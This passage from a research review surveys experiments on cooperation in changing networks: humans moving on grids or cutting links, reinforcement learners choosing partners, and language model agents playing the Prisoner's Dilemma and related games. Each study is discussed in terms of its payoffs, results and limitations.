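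In the imitation models, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster keeps cooperating if it can see another cooperator earning more than the defectors. The students could not see earnings and reacted to what their neighbours did. Those who cooperated between 10 and 50 per cent of the time behaved as "moody" conditional cooperators. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated, but after defecting they usually defected again. This makes a cluster fragile, because the cooperators at its edge face defectors who seldom change.

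Players moved a lot at first, but by the end only 10 to 20 per cent moved in a given round. Cooperators and defectors both moved less when they had more cooperating neighbours. Cooperators with more than four defecting neighbours were especially likely to leave, while those with only a few tended to stay. Since a defecting neighbour doesn't lower a cooperator's score when S = 0, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez attribute the late moves to spite, meaning that players left to deny others a benefit. But a cooperator might also leave to look for cooperating neighbours, who are worth 6 points each, so the moves alone are weak evidence of spite.

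The experiment involved 80 students in four sessions. It had no comparison group that had to stay still, so its results are compared with other researchers' experiments on full, fixed grids, where cooperation also settled at about 20 per cent. A large benefit from movement is therefore unlikely under these conditions, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

Fixed networks have generally done little for cooperation among people. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed 400 players on square grids, some with fixed neighbours and some with new ones after every interaction, and noted that cooperation was far lower than models predict. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) arranged groups of 24 in five networks and found that the choice of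 network had no significant effect on contributions. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* discusses one explanation, that people often switch strategies spontaneously and so break up groups of cooperators. Perc and colleagues add that most of these experiments used too small a benefit. Later experiments found that fixed networks can stabilise cooperation if the benefit divided by the cost exceeds the number of neighbours. In the Lausanne experiment that ratio was 3, while the average number of neighbours rose from 2.4 to about 4 as players crowded together. The condition applies to fixed networks, but it suggests that crowding may have made cooperation harder.

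### Cutting and forming links

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) studied people who could change partners without moving. Participants played online in groups averaging 20 people, and each began with about four neighbours. In every round, each player chose whether to give up 50 points per neighbour so that each neighbour received 100. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

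Between rounds, the computer picked some pairs at random and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That member could then cut the link between them, or create one if they had none. The computer picked 30 per cent of all pairs in one condition and 10 per cent in another. In a third condition the network stayed fixed, and in a fourth the computer reshuffled it every round.

Cooperation held steady only when 30 per cent of pairs could change. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) re-analysed the data from three of the conditions. Its decision counts imply that, averaged over the game, people cooperated about 62 per cent of the time when 30 per cent of pairs could change, 55 per cent when 10 per cent could, and 48 per cent in the fixed network. The gap was wider in later rounds because cooperation declined in the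 10 per cent and fixed-network conditions.

Players tended to cut links to defectors and form links with cooperators, which can remove the advantage of defecting. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours earns 200 points a round, while a defector with the same neighbours earns 400. If two of the four cut their links, the defector also earns only 200.

### Why defectors start cooperating

According to Perc and colleagues, changing partners helps sustain cooperation largely because defectors switch to cooperating. It could also protect cooperators, giving them less reason to give up, but Jordan and colleagues found that cooperators with more defecting neighbours were more likely to defect themselves, however freely the network could change.

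In a fixed network, defectors were more likely to switch to cooperating if many of their neighbours cooperated. When 30 per cent of pairs could change whether they were linked, neighbours' behaviour made no clear difference during the first four rounds, and defectors often switched even when most of their neighbours were defecting. From the fifth round on, when few new links were forming, defectors responded to their neighbours' behaviour as they did in the fixed network.

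Jordan and colleagues suggest that these defectors cooperated to attract new partners. Potential partners see only a player's latest action, so a defector can look like a cooperator after one round of cooperation. In support of this explanation, players who had just gained more new neighbours were less influenced by what their neighbours had done. The Harvard Crimson (2011) also reported that people who had refused to give were twice as eager to cooperate after a group excluded them. This evidence is indirect because the motive is inferred from when people started cooperating.

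On the grid, a defector has much less to gain by switching to cooperation. Only its current neighbours can observe the switch, so a cooperator two cells away cannot identify it as a good neighbour.

Perc and colleagues warn against reading too much into experiments that reproduce a model's incentives, because players may simply work out that cooperating earns more under the experiment's rules. The results show that the opportunity to change partners can promote cooperation, but not how often it does so in daily life.

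### Choosing partners and the cost of keeping a defector

Players in the experiment by Rand and colleagues could change only randomly selected links. In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) let players choose which links to change. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds with T = 7, R = 4, P = 1 and S = −1. Players could see what everyone had done in up to five previous rounds. Depending on the condition, they could change links after every one, three or six rounds, making up to one, three or five changes each time. Any player could cut a link alone, but a new link needed both players' consent.

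When players could change partners at least every three rounds, cooperation stayed between 80 and 100 per cent for most of the game and collapsed near the end. One change every three rounds was enough to increase cooperation significantly, and additional changes helped less and less. A single opportunity halfway through the game had only a small effect. Wang, Suri and Watts therefore found no evidence for the minimum rate, proposed in earlier work, below which changing partners has no effect. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* instead reports that cooperation is highest when ties change at an intermediate rate.

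Players rarely used their link changes to drop defectors, because a new link to a cooperator earns a cooperator 4 points a round, while cutting a link to a defector saves only 1. Only 10 per cent of changes were cuts, and cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of defectors' proposals. Defectors therefore kept their partners, and when a few defectors appeared in later rounds, cooperators began defecting instead of cutting them off.

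To test this explanation, Wang, Suri and Watts lowered S to −5 and P to −1. Cutting off a defector now saved a cooperator more than a new cooperating partner would bring, and two defectors no longer gained from keeping their link. Cuts rose to 22 per cent of link changes. Cooperation came close to 100 per cent and lasted longer, even though cooperators now lost much more when exploited. Lowering S makes cooperation riskier in a fixed network, but when people can cut links, it also gives them a stronger reason to leave defectors.

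Only 108 people took part in the 94 games, so the average person played in about 21 of them. The analysis adjusts for experience, but newcomers might cooperate less reliably than people with this much practice.

### Paying to know the next partner

Players in these experiments could find out for free what a potential partner had done. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2014), in *Know Thy Neighbor*, tested what happens when players have to pay for this information. Groups of 20 played 15 rounds with T = 20, R = 10, P = 0 and S = −10, one fifth of the payoffs in Rand and colleagues' game. Everyone started with four neighbours.

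In each round, after choosing an action, players learned how many of their neighbours had cooperated. They could then cut one link, choosing whether to drop a cooperator or a defector, or ask for a random new partner. Both players had to accept a new link, and before deciding, each could pay to see what the other had just done. The price was 0, 4 or 8 points:

| Price of information | Cooperation in the last five rounds | Potential partners that cooperators checked | Average number of neighbours at the end |
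|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 95% | About 6 |
| 4 | 57% | Just under 80% | About 5 |
| 8 | 38% | About 60% | Below 4 |

In all three conditions, players could drop a known defector for free, so the price affected only their ability to refuse a defector before playing with them. The fall from 75 to 38 per cent is therefore good evidence that being able to refuse defectors adds a lot to being able to leave them, at least when cooperators lose 10 points each time they meet one.

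Checking a potential partner protects a cooperator from the loss of meeting a defector. If the cooperator can drop a defector after one round, checking is worth spending 4 points on only when the other player's chance of defecting is above 40 per cent, and 8 points only when it is above 80 per cent. Defectors had almost no reason to check, since they lost nothing by meeting one another. As fewer cooperators checked, more defectors could find partners without changing their behaviour.

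At a price of 4, some groups ended with mostly cooperators and others with mostly defectors, so the average of 57 per cent does not describe a typical group. At a price of 8, defectors always prevailed. The experiment used only six groups, each playing twice, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Researchers have not settled how much of the cooperation in changing networks comes from reputation and how much from the freedom to change partners. *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* attributes it to reputation, based on the finding that links between cooperators lasted longer when players could see more of each other's past actions. But *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, which reports an experiment with 2,675 people, states that earlier work on changing networks did not separate the two influences. Gallo and Yan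 (2015), in *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, also note that earlier experiments never varied what players knew about others' past actions.

Reputation can be useful even when it is partly false. In *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016), players could pay to make their records look more cooperative, and the overall level of cooperation hardly changed.

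### Why moving on a grid worked so much worse

The experiments differ in what partners are worth as well as in how players change them:

| Experiment | Points a cooperator gets from a cooperating partner | Points a cooperator gets from a defecting partner | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving on a grid | 6 | 0 | Falls from about 40% to about 20% |
| Changing randomly picked links | 50 | −50 | Steady, averaging about 62% |
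| Choosing partners, mild losses | 4 | −1 | 80–100% until near the end |
| Choosing partners, heavy losses | 4 | −5 | Close to 100% until near the end |
| Free information about new partners | 10 | −10 | Rises from just under 50% to about 80% |

On the grid, a cooperator gains nothing directly by leaving a defector. That probably made players less willing to move, but it can't explain most of the difference. When players could choose partners and losses were mild, they also had little reason to cut off defectors, yet at least 80 per cent cooperated for most of the game.

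Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez attribute this to players being unable to drop one neighbour at a time. A player who steps to the right, for example, loses any neighbours in the three cells on their left, cooperators and defectors alike. A defector left behind can also follow, since it can move just as far in a round, and nobody on the grid can refuse a neighbour.

They conclude that clusters promote cooperation only if people have "complete control" over their choice of partners. The experiments with links show that this claim is too strong. Players in the experiment by Rand and colleagues could change only the links the computer offered them, yet cooperation held steady. They could, though, drop one defector without losing their other partners.

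Whether people cut or form links also matters for cooperation. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Shirado and Christakis found that extra opportunities to cut links increased cooperation, while randomly encouraging cooperators and defectors to connect reduced it. A single step on the grid can both cut and form links, by moving a cooperator away from one defector and next to another.

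Missing information probably contributed as well. In the experiment with priced information, cooperation suffered when people accepted partners without knowing how they behaved, and players on the grid had no way to check a new neighbour. But even at the highest price, 38 per cent of players cooperated, compared with about 20 per cent on the grid. Differences in payoffs and in the freedom to cut single links could account for the remaining difference.

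The limit of one cell per move is harder to assess, because the experiment did not vary it. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez ruled out long jumps because these would have required a bigger grid and many more participants. In the simulations, longer moves helped agents that could compare destinations before moving, but sometimes harmed cooperation when agents moved blindly. Players on this grid moved almost blindly, so longer jumps might not have helped them.

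Conditional cooperation cannot explain the difference by itself, since defection also spread between neighbours in the experiments with links. But conditional cooperation does make imprecise movement more damaging. A player's action applies to all its neighbours, so a cooperator who retaliates against one defector also defects against its other neighbours, and some of them may then defect in turn. Players who can cut their link to the defector can avoid this, though they don't always do so.

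How people respond to a new partner also depends on how settled they are in their choice to cooperate or defect. Zhu re-analysed an online experiment with 1,462 people in 80 sessions. It used the same 50-point cost and 100-point benefit as Rand and colleagues' experiment, and 30 per cent of pairs were eligible to change their connection each round. People who took longer to decide were more likely to switch their choice in the next round. When defectors took about 2.7 times as long, their odds of cooperating next rose by 44 per cent, while the same increase lowered cooperators' odds of cooperating again by 24 per cent. Quick defectors were more willing than slow ones to connect with anyone, and quick cooperators were less willing than slow ones to connect with defectors.

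Some defectors are therefore close to cooperating, and cutting ties with them may waste a chance to get them to cooperate. Zhu describes an AI system by McKee and colleagues that recommended links based on each player's history. It learned by reinforcement which recommendations increased cooperation. The system tended to connect cooperators with defectors in early rounds and to separate them later.

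## Agents that learn by reinforcement

The people in these experiments did not simply copy whichever neighbour earned most. Reinforcement learners don't need to copy anyone either, because they try actions and repeat the ones that brought them higher payoffs. On a partly empty grid, being able to move increases cooperation among these learners only a little. When they can choose partners based on the partners' past actions, cooperation often becomes the usual outcome, although much depends on what they know about the candidates.

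### Q-learning

Most of the work uses Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number for each action it could take in each situation, or state. This number, the Q-value, estimates the total payoff that will follow, with later payoffs counting for less. After taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, the agent updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + γ × highest Q-value in s′).

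The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces the old estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight future payoffs get. Suppose α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8, and an action with a Q-value of 2 brings a payoff of 1.4 and leads to a state whose best Q-value is also 2. The action's new Q-value is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (1.4 + 1.6) = 2.75. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Without this exploration, it might never learn that another action yields a higher payoff.

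### Cooperate, defect or move

Mangold and colleagues put Q-learners on a grid of 100 by 100 sites, some of them empty, and had them play the weak game with their four neighbours, mostly at T = 1.4. An agent's state is only whether it last cooperated or defected. Each run starts with a random mix of the two. The experiments differ in the actions they offer:

| Available actions | Cooperation |
|---|---|
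| Cooperate, defect | Very low on a full grid, rising as the grid empties |
| Cooperate, defect, move | Varies little with mobility |
| Copy the best neighbour, move | Absent at most settings, with a peak near density 0.6 at low mobility |
| Copy the best neighbour, stay unchanged, move | A higher peak, and cooperation at somewhat lower densities too |

In the first two experiments, agents know nothing about their neighbours except what they can infer from their own payoffs. An agent whose move succeeds plays at its new site, while one whose move fails loses its turn.

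Mangold and colleagues write that cooperation decreases when these agents are mobile, but also that low mobility produces the least cooperation. The two claims are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the first compares agents that have the move action with agents that lack it, while the second compares different mobilities among agents that have it. These comparisons could give different results because an agent that keeps choosing to move when mobility is near zero wastes its turns. Mangold and colleagues suggest that defectors can easily exploit cooperators stuck in this way. On either reading, the differences are small, and a little movement does not bring these agents the benefit it brings to agents that copy the best earner.

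### Why some cooperation remains

Cooperation among the learners that could not move never fell to zero, even at temptations that quickly eliminate cooperators under common imitation rules. Mangold and colleagues explain that nobody earns anything once everyone defects, so the population settles into a mixture of cooperation and defection. But each learner does not know what everyone does and learns only that its own defection no longer earns it anything.

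The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation, which the simulations did not test. Because P = S = 0, an agent surrounded by defectors earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects. At the settings above, each unrewarded defection lowers a defector's Q-value for defecting by 15 per cent. That value can eventually fall below its Q-value for cooperating, and the agent then cooperates. In the strict game, an agent in the same position would earn more by defecting, so less cooperation would probably survive.

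Some of the measured cooperation comes from isolated agents. At a density of 0.1, about 66 per cent of randomly placed agents have no neighbours, so they earn nothing and in effect choose at random between cooperating and defecting. Half of them are counted as cooperators, so the cooperation rate would be about a third even if every other agent defected. At a density of 0.5, only 6 per cent of agents are isolated.

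Exploration has a much smaller direct effect. With ε at 0.02 and three actions, an agent randomly chooses to cooperate about once in 150 turns. That effect can last more than one turn, because an agent that cooperates once and then fails to move still counts as a cooperator. Even so, indifference among defectors probably matters more. A run with P slightly above zero could test this.

### Learning when to copy

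In the other two experiments, agents can change strategy only by copying their best-earning neighbour, so they learn when to copy and when to move, rather than whether to cooperate. As with other agents that only imitate, a population of defectors could therefore never start cooperating, even with exploration.

When agents could only copy and move, cooperators disappeared at almost every density and mobility. Very low mobility produced more cooperation than no mobility around a density of 0.593, but less at lower densities. In one pair of runs at a density of 0.593, defectors took over within 110 steps when mobility was 1, whereas clusters of cooperators remained after 100,000 steps when mobility was 0.01. The pattern resembles the original result for agents that always imitate before they move.

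Learning did add a difference in behaviour between cooperators and defectors. At a mobility of 0.1 and a density of 0.6, agents that chose to copy mostly formed cooperative clusters, and those that chose to move were mostly defectors. This is consistent with the payoffs. A cooperator inside a cluster earns well, and copying a cooperating neighbour changes nothing. A defector whose neighbours have all switched to defecting earns nothing until it finds new cooperators. High mobility lets these defectors reach clusters quickly, and a cluster soon collapses once its members copy the successful defector.

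Exploration itself may cause some of the damage at high mobility. These agents explored in 15 per cent of their turns, and half of those random choices were moves. If a neighbouring site was empty, even a cooperator that always prefers to copy would therefore leave its site about once in 13 turns at a mobility of 1, and about once in 1,300 turns at a mobility of 0.01.

The last experiment added an action that left an agent's strategy and position unchanged. The peak level of cooperation rose, and cooperation appeared at low mobility just below the percolation threshold, where it had previously vanished. Agents that stayed unchanged often surrounded those that copied. A cooperator that stays unchanged doesn't switch to defection when a neighbouring defector earns more, so it shields the copiers behind it. It also earns more inside a cluster than it would alone. Mangold and colleagues call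 this relationship symbiosis. The new action also cut the share of turns spent on random moves from 7.5 to 5 per cent, which may explain a little of the increase in cooperation.

### Learning where to go

Mangold and colleagues' agents learn whether to move but not in which direction. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) lets agents learn the direction too. Its 448 cooperators and 192 defectors live on a ring of 64 patches, and any number can share a patch. Cooperators give up some of their payoff to produce a resource that everyone on the patch consumes, and some of the resource spreads to neighbouring patches. Crowding lowers everyone's payoff. Each agent uses Q-learning to decide whether to stay or step left or right, based on resource levels and crowding in its own patch and the two beside it.

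When only cooperators learned, they gathered around the richest patches. Cooperators on poor patches with one richer neighbouring patch moved towards it 71 per cent of the time and away from it 8 per cent. Zhang and Zhao measured clustering by dividing the variance in the number of cooperators per patch by the mean, which gives about 1 for random placement. This ratio reached 24.7 when only cooperators learned and 7.9 when defectors learned at the same rate. Clustering disappeared when a simplified version of the learned rule no longer favoured richer patches. Agents can therefore learn to form clusters from their own payoffs and very local information, without the foresight that Helbing and Yu gave their agents.

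Yet learning lowered total welfare, from 2,199 when everyone moved at random to 1,977 when both types learned and 1,759 when only cooperators did. Clustering could not increase production, because the number of cooperators was fixed, but it more than doubled the losses from crowding when only cooperators learned. Penalizing agents during training for the crowding they imposed on others raised welfare to 2,203 when both types learned. Without the penalty, longer training reduced welfare further, and it eventually fell to 1,587 when both types learned.

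Agents in this model cannot switch between cooperating and defecting. The clusters raise assortment, but the experiment does not show whether learning agents in a cluster would start to cooperate.

### Picking partners by their last action

Partner choice has a much clearer effect on learners than movement does. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) was the starting point for this work. In each round, every agent picks another to play with, and the chosen agent cannot refuse. All agents can see each other's last action. The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The agents learn by deep Q-learning, in which neural networks estimate Q-values in place of a table. Each agent has one network for picking partners and another for playing.

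With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner selection, they also defected at first, since they had not yet learned whom to pick. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to find cooperators, mainly to exploit them. From about 5,000 episodes, agents increasingly defected against partners whose last action was defection, so exploitation earned lower rewards. By 10,000 episodes, about 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game, and mutual cooperation was the most common outcome. After 15,000 episodes, it accounted for a large majority of games.

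Cooperating benefits an agent in this model because more agents then pick it as a partner. Each round, an agent plays one game with the partner it picks and one with each agent that picks it. If three others pick a cooperator and cooperate with it, it earns 9 on top of its own game, while a defector that nobody picks earns at most 4 in the round. No game has a negative payoff, so being picked never lowers an agent's total, even if the other player exploits it.

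The most common strategy at the end was a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent copies its partner's last action, even if that action was against a different agent. An agent that defects against a defector looks like a defector itself in the next round, so fewer agents choose it as a partner. During the third phase, agents that always cooperated could therefore earn more than those that retaliated, although they depended on the retaliators to make exploitation unprofitable.

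This result comes closer to escaping defection than anything the learners on the grid achieved, because cooperation took over after nearly all agents had learned to defect. Exploration alone would make a defector cooperate in only 2.5 per cent of games, far below the final level of cooperation, but the shift to cooperation depended on it. When Anastassacos and colleagues reduced exploration too far, the population failed to reach cooperation even with twice as many episodes. Too much exploration sped up the early phases but left less cooperation at the end.

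Knowing a partner's past is not enough to make agents cooperate if they cannot use that knowledge to choose a different partner. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which reputations alone did not lead table-based learners to cooperate. Those learners cooperated only when their training included an extra reward or when some agents followed a fixed cooperative norm.

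### Learning to leave

Agents can also learn to cooperate when they can leave a partner but not choose the next one. *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) studied 20 Q-learners with the conventional payoffs and episodes of 20 rounds. Before each game, each agent decides whether to leave its partner and doesn't have to follow Out-for-Tat. If either partner leaves, the pair ends, and agents without a partner then pair up at random.

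The agents learned to defect within 500 episodes. Out-for-Tat then spread, followed much later by cooperation and tit-for-tat. By 100,000 episodes nearly 80 per cent of agents cooperated, and in longer runs the share settled at around 85 per cent. When agents were paired at random in every round, defection took over.

Out-for-Tat is easier to learn than cooperation because it doesn't require any sacrifice. Cooperators and defectors both benefit from staying with a cooperator, and leaving a defector usually does them no harm. Once enough agents follow the rule, cooperating also becomes worthwhile. Exploration helps because it keeps agents' cooperation rates varied, which makes a good partner worth keeping.

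Agents in Leung and Turrini's algorithm know slightly more than those in the exit models. Before playing a new partner, an agent sees that partner's last action, which was against someone else. It can't refuse to play a known defector, but it can defect first. Hit and run, in which a defector exploits one partner and leaves, is therefore less profitable than it would be among complete strangers.

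In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini simulated a network of 1,000 agents with an average of 30 neighbours each. The agents learned when to cut links, but chose between cooperation and defection by imitation. Even at T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, the whole population could end up cooperating if agents changed links fast enough relative to how often they copied one another.

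More than 90 per cent of agents adopted Out-for-Tat early on, however often links changed. When links changed too slowly, defectors took over anyway, and some agents then learned to keep every link, because a random replacement would probably defect too. Out-for-Tat is therefore partly a result of cooperation as well as a cause. In most runs, agents that had to learn the rule needed more frequent link changes to reach full cooperation than agents that followed it from the start.

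### What learners know about candidates

Anastassacos and colleagues let every agent see everyone's last action, which is a lot of information. Leung, Turrini and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, kept the same game and method of selection but restricted what agents could see:

| What an agent knows | Games with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Only what others last did to it | Below 20% |
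| The same, but chosen partners also learn whom to pick | Above 40% |
| Everyone's last action, 30 per cent of the time | About 85% |
| Its own experience, plus games it happens to observe | Above 90% |

In the last version, one random agent watches each game, and chosen partners again learn from the encounter. With 30 agents, each sees an average of one game per round besides its own. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation fell to about 85 per cent, but a second observer per game brought it back above 90 per cent.

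Agents that could rely only on their own experience picked an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 when they could observe others. They had little reason to try someone they knew nothing about, and they did badly when a familiar partner began to defect. A retaliator also gains little from being a good partner if few others can find out about it.

However, more information doesn't always help. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) gave 32 deep Q-learners a record of each candidate's last one, five or ten actions, with or without a number identifying the candidate. Each agent could pick any other agent as a partner, and the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost. They shifted all payoffs down so that exploited cooperators lost 0.3 and mutual defectors each lost 0.2. Being picked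 could therefore hurt an agent, unlike in the earlier model, but mutual cooperation still became common when agents did not see identities.

When agents saw a record of only one action, adding identities reduced mutual cooperation to below 30 per cent of games. With identities and a record of five or ten actions, mutual cooperation was above 50 per cent, and the confidence intervals overlapped with those for agents that saw no identities. Twenty runs per setting may be too few to rule out a smaller reduction.

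Son and colleagues explain the drop by how much each type has to learn. Few agents pick a defector, so a defector mainly needs to learn to exploit the one partner it picks. A popular cooperator faces many partners, and if it treats each identity separately, it has to learn to retaliate against every defector. A longer record makes identities less important, because the agent can apply one rule to everyone with a similar history. The result therefore concerns how these networks generalise from experience and does not mean that identifying a defector is harmful in itself.

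Longer records could also help exploiters choose their partners. An agent that always cooperates has almost no defections on its record, while a retaliator has some, so exploiters could pick the unconditional cooperators and avoid the retaliators. Without identities, mutual cooperation peaked at about the same level with every length of record, but it took about 100,000 rounds to do so with records of five or ten actions and about 50,000 with records of one.

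### Learners with fixed neighbours

Son and colleagues also ran their learners on fixed networks, where each agent played randomly assigned neighbours and saw only their last action. Agents defected more on denser networks. When each pair of agents had a probability above 0.2 of being linked, which gives an agent more than six neighbours on average, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.

Against a partner that copies the agent's last action, cooperating earns more than defecting if γ is greater than the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, which is one fifth here. The agents' γ was 0.99, well above this threshold. But an agent with many neighbours often faces a different one next time, possibly with a different strategy, so its current action has less influence on its later payoffs, as if γ were lower.

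The number of neighbours can't fully explain defection, because defection also increased when agents kept an average of four links but were fewer steps apart. Mutual defection stayed below 60 per cent when the average distance between two agents was more than 3.5 links, and it could exceed 90 per cent when the distance was below 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster through networks with shorter distances because a change in one agent's behaviour affects its neighbours first.

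In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) placed 900 deep Q-learners on a full grid and let each decide which of its four neighbours to play. Two neighbours played only if both agreed, so an agent could refuse a defector without moving away. Each agent saw what its neighbours had done in the last four rounds. In each round, it either cooperated with all its partners or defected against all of them.

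In the weak game, nearly everyone cooperated up to T = 1.20, but cooperation fell from 98.7 per cent there to 29.4 per cent at T = 1.26. Under the imitation rule that Ren and Zeng used for comparison, only 54 per cent cooperated at T = 1.1. Early in training, neighbouring cooperators agreed to play 77 per cent of the time and neighbouring defectors 45 per cent. Agents in the weak game gain by finding cooperators but not by avoiding defectors.

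These learners are less self-interested than the payoffs suggest, because their training reward also depends on how many neighbours took the same action and on the average payoff of the opposite action across the whole population. At T = 1.2, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 4.8, while a cooperator in its place would earn 4. If cooperators average about 3.5, as they did in these runs, Ren and Zeng's formula turns the defector's 4.8 into a training reward of about −1.9 and leaves the cooperator's at 4. The formula therefore removes the incentive to defect inside a cluster of cooperators.

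The comparison with imitation therefore mixes the effect of choosing partners with that of a different reward. Ren and Zeng's fairer comparison is with learners that could choose whether to cooperate but not whom to play, and those learners did worse. Memory also seemed to matter. Among agents that saw only the latest round, cooperation fell from 64 per cent at T = 1.20 to 19 per cent at T = 1.22, while it stayed high among agents with four rounds of memory. But the setting that lengthened their memory also averaged their payoffs over more rounds, so either change could explain the difference.

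## Language model agents in social dilemmas

The learners on the grid had no initial information about the payoffs from cooperating. A language model's training text, by contrast, usually includes discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the model is given its goal and the rules of the game in words. Its weights stay the same during play, so it adapts only through the record of past rounds in its prompt. Whether any agents in a population of language models defect, giving others a reason to leave, depends heavily on the model and the instructions. Some experiments also let agents choose or drop partners. Cooperation in these experiments was often high, but none of them isolates the effect of partner choice.

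### Is there mutual defection to escape?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without it. The prompts instructed each agent to maximise its own points, labelled the actions with neutral codes and never named the game.

The agents played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a pricing game in which two sellers can undercut each other, and an investment game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. To combine results across games, Tewolde and colleagues put all payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so a cooperator gives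 up 1 point and its partner gains 2. With these payoffs, the average score on the 0-to-1 scale equals the share of choices that were cooperative.

In one-shot games, the agents reached only 7 per cent of the way from full defection to full cooperation. Most of that came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the figure was 10 per cent, and one agent in six cooperating half the time would account for 8 points of that. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first.

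Tewolde and colleagues then changed the conditions of play:

| Condition | All four games | After selection for high earners | Prisoner's Dilemma only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| Repeated game with a fixed partner | 59% | 99% | 77% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's past rounds | 32% | No figure | 41% |
| Changing partners, with a record that also covers the partner's earlier partners | 23% | No figure | 36% |
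| Mediator | 70% | 100% | 83% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% | 84% |

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision to it. It follows a public rule, such as cooperating if everyone has delegated and defecting otherwise. A contract is a binding set of payments between the players, such as a payment to anyone who cooperates. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Both require someone to carry out the rule or enforce the payments, whereas an agent can leave a partner without such an institution.

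The selection figures come from a calculation in which all six agents start with equal shares of the population and those that earn more become more common. This represents users switching to better-performing models, while the models stay the same. With a fixed partner, agents that cooperated with one another became more common, and cooperation became almost universal. In one-shot games the opposite happened, because GPT-4o earned the least and disappeared. There are no such figures for changing partners, because the calculation needs a score for each pairing, and each agent's score there depends on a sequence of random encounters.

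Even the 99 per cent figure describes survival from a mixed start. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these arrangements can in theory support full cooperation among purely self-interested agents, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under each.

### Strangers with a record

*CoopEval* changed partners at random, and agents could not leave, refuse or choose a partner. The figures of 32 and 23 per cent therefore measure how agents treat strangers whose past they can see. Tewolde and colleagues mention theoretical work on games where a player can stay with a partner or look for another. They place this case between a fixed partner and changing partners with records, but they did not test it.

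Weak incentives cannot explain why cooperation was so much lower with changing partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains an agent 1 point. The defection stays on the agent's record for three rounds, and if partners defect in response during those rounds, the agent loses 1 point in each. Each further round occurs with a probability of 0.8, so the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points.

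The agents used the records mainly to punish. After a partner defected, they defected against it 80 to 100 per cent of the time. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, so building a good record brought little reward. Punishment can also spread when partners change, because an agent that punishes a defector adds a defection to its own record. The fuller record should prevent this, since it shows whom the agent was punishing. Yet it led to slightly less cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

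With the simpler record, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 54 to 32 per cent as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although a longer expected game should make a good reputation more valuable. With a fixed partner, the same change had no clear effect.

### Models that cooperate anyway

Other models cooperate even when defecting would earn them more. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models over 100 rounds with fixed and shuffled partners, using payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions. Falcon stayed above 87 per cent, and Gemma fell only from 93 per cent with a fixed partner to 88 per cent with shuffled ones. Phi and Llama 3.1 cooperated more with shuffled partners, with Phi rising from 28 to 50 per cent. In the comparison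 experiment with humans, cooperation fell from 56 per cent with fixed partners to 28.5 per cent with shuffled ones.

In the shuffled condition, the agent was told that its opponent would change every round, but it actually played a single agent with no memory. Such an opponent cannot retaliate or pass on a reputation, so the agent had no strategic reason to cooperate. Qwen earned 300 points there, so its opponent must have cooperated in all 100 rounds. Qwen would have earned 400 by always defecting. Each model also seems to have been run only once per condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

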